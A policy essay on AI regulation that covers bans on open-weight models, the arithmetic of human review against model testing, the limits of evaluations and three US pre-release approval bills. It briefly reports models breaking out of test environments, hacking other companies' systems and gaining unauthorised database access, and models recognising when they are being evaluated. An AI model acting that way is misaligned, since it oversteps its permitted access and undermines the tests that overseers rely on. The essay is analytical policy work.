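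A restriction is easiest to enforce when a few companies keep their weights private and run the models on their own servers. In June Anthropic could switch off Fable everywhere within hours of receiving the government's letter. Such companies have a great deal to lose, so an official needs little more than a letter to make them comply. But as the reseller networks show, even these companies can more easily switch off a model for everyone than keep a particular group from using it.

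The House Homeland Security Committee compares published weights with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which many small American carriers bought despite warnings and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. A model can pass into other products under new names, and the committee considers it far harder to trace than a radio on a tower. The committee examined the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

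A ban could still work on companies like these. If Congress forbade American businesses to use Kimi, most large ones would probably stop, because an employee could report them and a customer could sue. Websites that distribute weights could remove the files, and cloud companies could refuse to run them. This would reduce new downloads, but it wouldn't delete copies that people already have. It would also make the largest models expensive to use, since few people own enough chips to run them.

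Criminals are already breaking the law, so they have no reason to comply with a ban on a model or its provider. The committee reports that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn with an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

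### The cost of a mistake

A mistaken order against a central provider harms all its users at once. For 18 days, the June order kept Fable from all its customers, including hospitals that had no interest in its hacking abilities. If officials had overestimated the danger, those customers lost access for no benefit. But the government was able to reverse the order.

If an order to delete a dangerous open-weight model misses even one copy, the model may remain available permanently. Suppose 1,000 organisations have downloaded the weights and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying the order. On average, ten will keep a copy, and the chance that all 1,000 obey is about one in 23,000. Any organisation that keeps a copy could put the weights back on the internet.

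How much evasion matters depends on the purpose of the ban. With 99% compliance, a ban meant to keep patients' records off Chinese servers achieves nearly all of its benefit, but one meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers may achieve almost nothing. To keep the tool from them, the government has to act before the developer publishes the weights, which it can't do if the developer is in another country.

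When a model runs on central servers, officials can act more narrowly. They can set an end date, block new accounts first, or let organisations they have already checked keep their access. In June the US government made an exception for such organisations with Mythos 5, but only after cutting everyone off. If it had made the exception from the start, those organisations wouldn't have lost access.

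## Whether human review can replace evaluating the model

A government that wants to keep a hacking model away from attackers has to find out what the model can do before its developer publishes it. This requires evaluating the model, which is slow and expensive and must be repeated for each new model. Human review looks like a way to avoid that work, because if the hospital's clinicians stop every wrong letter, it hardly matters which model wrote the drafts or how often it makes mistakes.

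This argument for replacing evaluation with review has four premises:

- A model can cause harm only through its outputs.
- Someone reviews each output before it takes effect.
- The reviewer can recognise an error when she sees one.
- Review stays as good when the number of outputs grows and errors become rare.

All four premises can hold at once. A translator who checks a machine's draft of a short contract knows both languages and has the whole afternoon, and the draft has no effect until she sends it. The hospital's letters fit the premises less well, and a company that uses AI agents may satisfy none of them.

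### Harm before anyone reads an output

Even a perfect check of a letter does not protect a patient whose records leaked from the software supplier's servers. Models can also do damage while their developers are still testing them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, also notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

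A rule that binds hospitals and newspapers can't prevent a model from causing harm during the developer's tests, because those organizations may not have the model yet. Legislators could require the developer's own staff to approve each command during testing. But some tests are meant to show what a model does without supervision, and those need secure containment instead.

Human review also doesn't help when the reviewer wants to cause harm. For example, a criminal might carefully check code written by a model before using it to break into a bank.

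### Agents that act many times

Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to write to every patient whose blood test is overdue. The agent searches the records, sends a list of 4,000 patients to an outside address-checking service, and drafts the letters. A clinician reads all the letters and finds nothing wrong with them, but the outside company now has the patients' names and test histories.

The hospital could instead have someone approve every action. If the task takes 200 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, the reviewer would spend 100 minutes on approvals, which may remove most of the reason for using an agent.

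Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 actions is 87%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes lowers this only to 55%. To bring it below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 97% of them. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent may notice and repair one or build on it, but the calculation shows how much harder the reviewer's job becomes as tasks get longer.

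Some harmful sequences also contain no single action that looks wrong. Finding a file, compressing it and uploading it are all routine.

A more practical rule would require human approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. But someone would still have to evaluate how the agent behaves to decide which actions it can safely take alone.

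### Errors that reviewers miss

A clinician who can spot a wrong dose in a letter drafted by a model may not notice that the letter leaves out a treatment option, because nothing on the page is false. Errors also tend to get harder to spot as models improve, because the obvious ones disappear first.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking for a target object in cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in 100 did. Checking a letter against a record is a different task, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to expect lower catch rates in ordinary work than in the physician trials.

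The cost of review per error caught also rises as errors become rarer. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 letters at three minutes each, which takes 50 hours. If 100 of the letters are wrong and she catches 60, the hospital pays for 50 minutes of her time per error caught. If only ten are wrong and she catches three, it pays for almost 17 hours. A manager who sees the second figure will be tempted to give her more letters and less time.

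### The arithmetic of review

Let *p* be the share of the model's drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct drafts that she spoils, for example by "correcting" a dose that was already right. The share of letters still wrong after review is

residual error = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first part is the number of errors she misses, and the second is the number she introduces. The table applies the formula to 10,000 letters, with *f* at 0.5% throughout. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

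| | Weak model | Better model, equally alert reviewer | Better model, less alert reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts (*p*) | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors caught (*d*) | 600 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Errors missed | 400 | 40 | 70 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 45 | About 50 | About 50 |
| Letters wrong after review | 445 (4.45%) | About 90 (0.9%) | About 120 (1.2%) |

Two hospitals could follow the same review procedure with equally alert clinicians, and the one with the weaker model would still send out five times as many wrong letters. So a statute that specifies only the procedure doesn't determine how safe patients are.

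In the last column, review increases the number of wrong letters from the 100 the better model would have produced alone to about 120, even though a clinician reads every letter. Review reduces the number of errors only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. When the model's error rate is 1%, this reviewer has to catch about half the model's errors to offset the errors that review introduces.

That calculation treats every error as equally serious. The less alert reviewer removes 30 errors and adds about 50, so her review still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 1.7 times as harmful as those she adds.

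A hospital might hope to skip separate tests and work out *p* from its reviewers' corrections. If *c* is the share of letters they change, then

*p* = (*c* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

and the hospital can estimate *d* and *f* by planting known errors among known good letters. This works quite well for the weak model. The reviewer changes 645 of the 10,000 letters, which gives the correct answer of 10%.

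It works badly for the better model with the less alert reviewer. She changes about 80 letters, more than half of which were already right. The hospital would put the model's error rate at 1.7% if it believed that *f* was 0.3%, but at 0.3% if it believed that *f* was 0.7%. As the model improves, the reviewers' corrections reveal less about it, so the hospital has a greater need for a separate test.

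### How much models differ

A legislator can't ignore *p*, because models differ in how many mistakes they make. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

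These rates cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that can answer 95% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong about 3% of the time. One that can answer only 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong about 7% of the time. But a tendency to guess makes review harder whatever the overall rate. If the model marks a patient's current dose as not found, the clinician knows what to look up, whereas an invented dose looks like every other number in the letter. The same reviewer can therefore have a different *d* for two models with the same *p*.

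Chatbots differ in how often they get voting information wrong. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated overall. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

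Suppose an election office had staff check a chatbot's answers before voters saw them, and the staff caught 60% of errors but made 0.5% of correct answers wrong. About 14% of Claude's answers would still be wrong, compared with about 4% of ChatGPT's. An office using Claude would reduce errors more by switching to ChatGPT than by hiring reviewers who caught 80% of errors instead of 60%.

The two tests also rank the companies differently. OpenAI's model guessed more often than Anthropic's, but ChatGPT gave fewer wrong answers about voting. The tests may have covered different versions of the models, but a model can also be reliable at one task and poor at another. A hospital choosing software for patient letters would therefore learn little about its risk from a general ranking.

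### What tests miss

Evaluation also has weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues argued in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do but miss its failures on easy tasks. They built a set of 544 questions that are easy for people from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

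The failure rate rose from about 3% to 14% because the scoring changed. Since the researchers chose questions that a model had already failed, neither figure estimates the failure rate in everyday work. The gap still matters to the hospital, which needs a correct letter for every patient with kidney disease, no matter how the doctor phrased the notes.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that study, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model could therefore do very well on typed records and badly on scanned drug charts, and an average score would hide the difference.

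Measuring rare errors also requires very large tests. Suppose a law allowed only models that misstate a dose in fewer than one in 10,000 letters. To show with 95% confidence that a model met this limit, a laboratory would need about 30,000 test letters without a single wrong dose. At three minutes each, checking them by hand would take 1,500 hours, and the people checking would miss some errors too. Testers have a large advantage over the hospital's reviewers, because they can agree on the right answers in advance and reuse them for the next model. However, if the test letters leak into a model's training data, a good score may only show that the model has seen them before.

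Results can also depend on how testers access the model. Anthropic pointed out that part of the voting test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. A hospital's software adds its own instructions and the patient's record to every request, so testing the model alone may not show how the finished product will perform. It is safer to test the product as clinicians will use it.

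A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This matters more for tests of deception or sabotage than for the hospital's letters, because there is no obvious reason why a model would misstate doses only when it isn't being tested. Testers can reduce the problem by using cases from real work.

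Finally, results go out of date. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure may no longer describe the product voters use. A regulator who relies on old results makes much the same mistake as one who assumes the hospital's reviewers are as alert as they were last year.

### Letting test results set the amount of review

Human review and model evaluation have somewhat complementary strengths. A clinician checking a letter to a patient sees what the current version of the software wrote, but she can't see how often the software makes errors. Testing can measure that error rate, but only on invented or past cases and perhaps on an older version. A rule can combine the two by using test results to decide how much review to require.

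Suppose the hospital sends 10,000 letters a month. Testing shows that the software gets 3% of the 2,000 letters about changed doses wrong and 0.1% of the 8,000 routine letters, for a total of 68 wrong drafts. Clinicians could read every letter, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. If they catch 30% of the errors and introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct drafts, about 97 letters will be wrong after review.

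The hospital could instead have its reviewers read only the dose letters, at seven and a half minutes each, which takes 250 hours. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 60%, about 42 letters will still be wrong, including eight routine letters that nobody read. This would halve the reviewers' hours and cut errors by more than half. These figures are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on whether extra time improves the catch rate.

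This also depends on the test being right. If the software got 1% of routine letters wrong, 80 bad letters would go out unread each month. The hospital could have clinicians read a random 400 of the routine letters each month before they are sent. A sensible rule might be to return to reading every letter if the clinicians found two or more errors in a month's sample. If the clinicians caught 60% of the errors in the sample, they would detect the problem within one month about 69% of the time and within two months about 90% of the time. If the test had been right, the rule would raise a false alarm in only about one month in 40.

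A law could also set the amount of review case by case, so that a person checks only the outputs the system is uncertain about, as in the conformal prediction that Sterz and colleagues describe. This fails when the system is confident but wrong, and a model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly gives unreliable estimates of its own uncertainty. Independent signals, such as the second opinions from other models in the nudge trial, may work better.

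A law could also reduce review as good results accumulate, as Utah's prescription pilots do. It should allow this only for the version of the AI that produced those results, and restore full review after any change that could plausibly affect errors, until the new version has passed the same test.

The most ambitious design would **cap the residual error**, for example by allowing no more than 1% of the hospital's letters to be wrong when they went out. With the weak model in the table, clinicians would have to catch about 94.5% of errors, which few could manage, so the hospital would have to buy better software. With the better model, it could just meet the cap without any review. Many legislators would be uncomfortable with sending unreviewed letters, but patients would get far fewer wrong letters than from the weak model with full review.

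A cap is a rule on results, and it is hard to enforce because someone must measure *p*, *d* and *f*. A small clinic couldn't test thousands of letters, but one laboratory could measure *p* for every clinic that uses the same version and settings, because the software works in much the same way in all of them. Each clinic would then only have to test its own reviewers with planted errors. The cap should also weight errors by their seriousness, or a hospital could meet it by fixing the trivial ones. Banks already validate models partly in this way, by comparing a model's estimates with what borrowers later do, but a hospital may never learn that a letter was wrong.

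### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have made three serious proposals to evaluate the most advanced models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
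|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | The conditions for government approval | Safety standards set by the government |
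| How the government can stop a release | Power to block a dangerous model | It can withhold approval | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original, bipartisan bill in July. That version set duties by developer size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

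Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release distributed by Targeted News Service. The act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing the Trump administration's current practice.

The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally as well as before release. Of the three proposals, it therefore does the most to address harms that arise before any customer has a model. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers a reason to look for dangers the official tests miss.

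The SAFE draft contains something close to a review requirement. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. As with the clinician and her 300 letters, regulators would then have to decide what makes oversight meaningful when AI writes thousands of experiments and a handful of researchers approve them.

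These proposals concern severe dangers from the most advanced models. A model could pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and still get 10% of the hospital's letters wrong. Federal approval would therefore not give the hospital the error rate it needs, and treating approval as proof of accuracy would be a serious mistake.

### The case for approval before release

A reviewer or court may act too late to prevent some harms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, no order can reliably recall them. Mark and Scher (2025) observe in *Governing AI R&D* that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting for a disaster could be fatal with AI systems more capable than people, because there may be no chance to recover and write better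 rules.

Approval regulation requires the developer to demonstrate safety before proceeding. Mark and Scher describe three existing versions. Aviation regulators certify a design and then separately approve its manufacture, drug regulators follow a product through several stages of testing, and nuclear regulators require permission to build and operate a reactor, as well as features that prevent accidents. An AI regulator could combine these versions by approving training, internal use and release separately.

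A release test, like a reviewer, will miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would block an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones each year, so most of the blocked models would be safe. The test would still be worth having if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. That condition is easy to meet for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it may not be for one that writes slightly more persuasive spam.

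### The case against

The calculation assumes that the government can run a good test on time. Discussing an earlier blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a release requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. If CAISI falls behind, it must either delay safe models or let dangerous ones be released. Mark and Scher, who are sympathetic to approval regulation, also think ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

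They expect approval rules to survive most constitutional challenges in the United States. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval process with proper procedural safeguards. But an agency would need clear authority from Congress, which is one advantage of these bills over the informal system of June 2026.

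Ziosi and colleagues describe a further dilemma in regulating AI, which changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late rules may leave people unprotected. California's SB 53 responds by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims, so that later laws can be based on better evidence. This is a sensible way to learn about dangers that emerge gradually, but it is much weaker protection against the first model that can do something catastrophic.

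Supporters of independent verifiers think they could adapt faster than a statute. In a statement on the July version of FRONTIER, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real outcomes. Competition could also push standards down if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as New York City employers do for audits of their hiring tools. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

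Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Most measures in the SAFE draft would start 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government could stop models without having the bill's system for testing them. The June order against Fable came under roughly the same conditions.

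Since tests will often be inconclusive, it matters who bears the burden of proof. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this bill might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If a test left real doubt about whether a model could help build a pathogen, the MONITOR Act would presumably keep the model off the market until the developer resolved that doubt, while Anthropic's draft would have let the developer release it.
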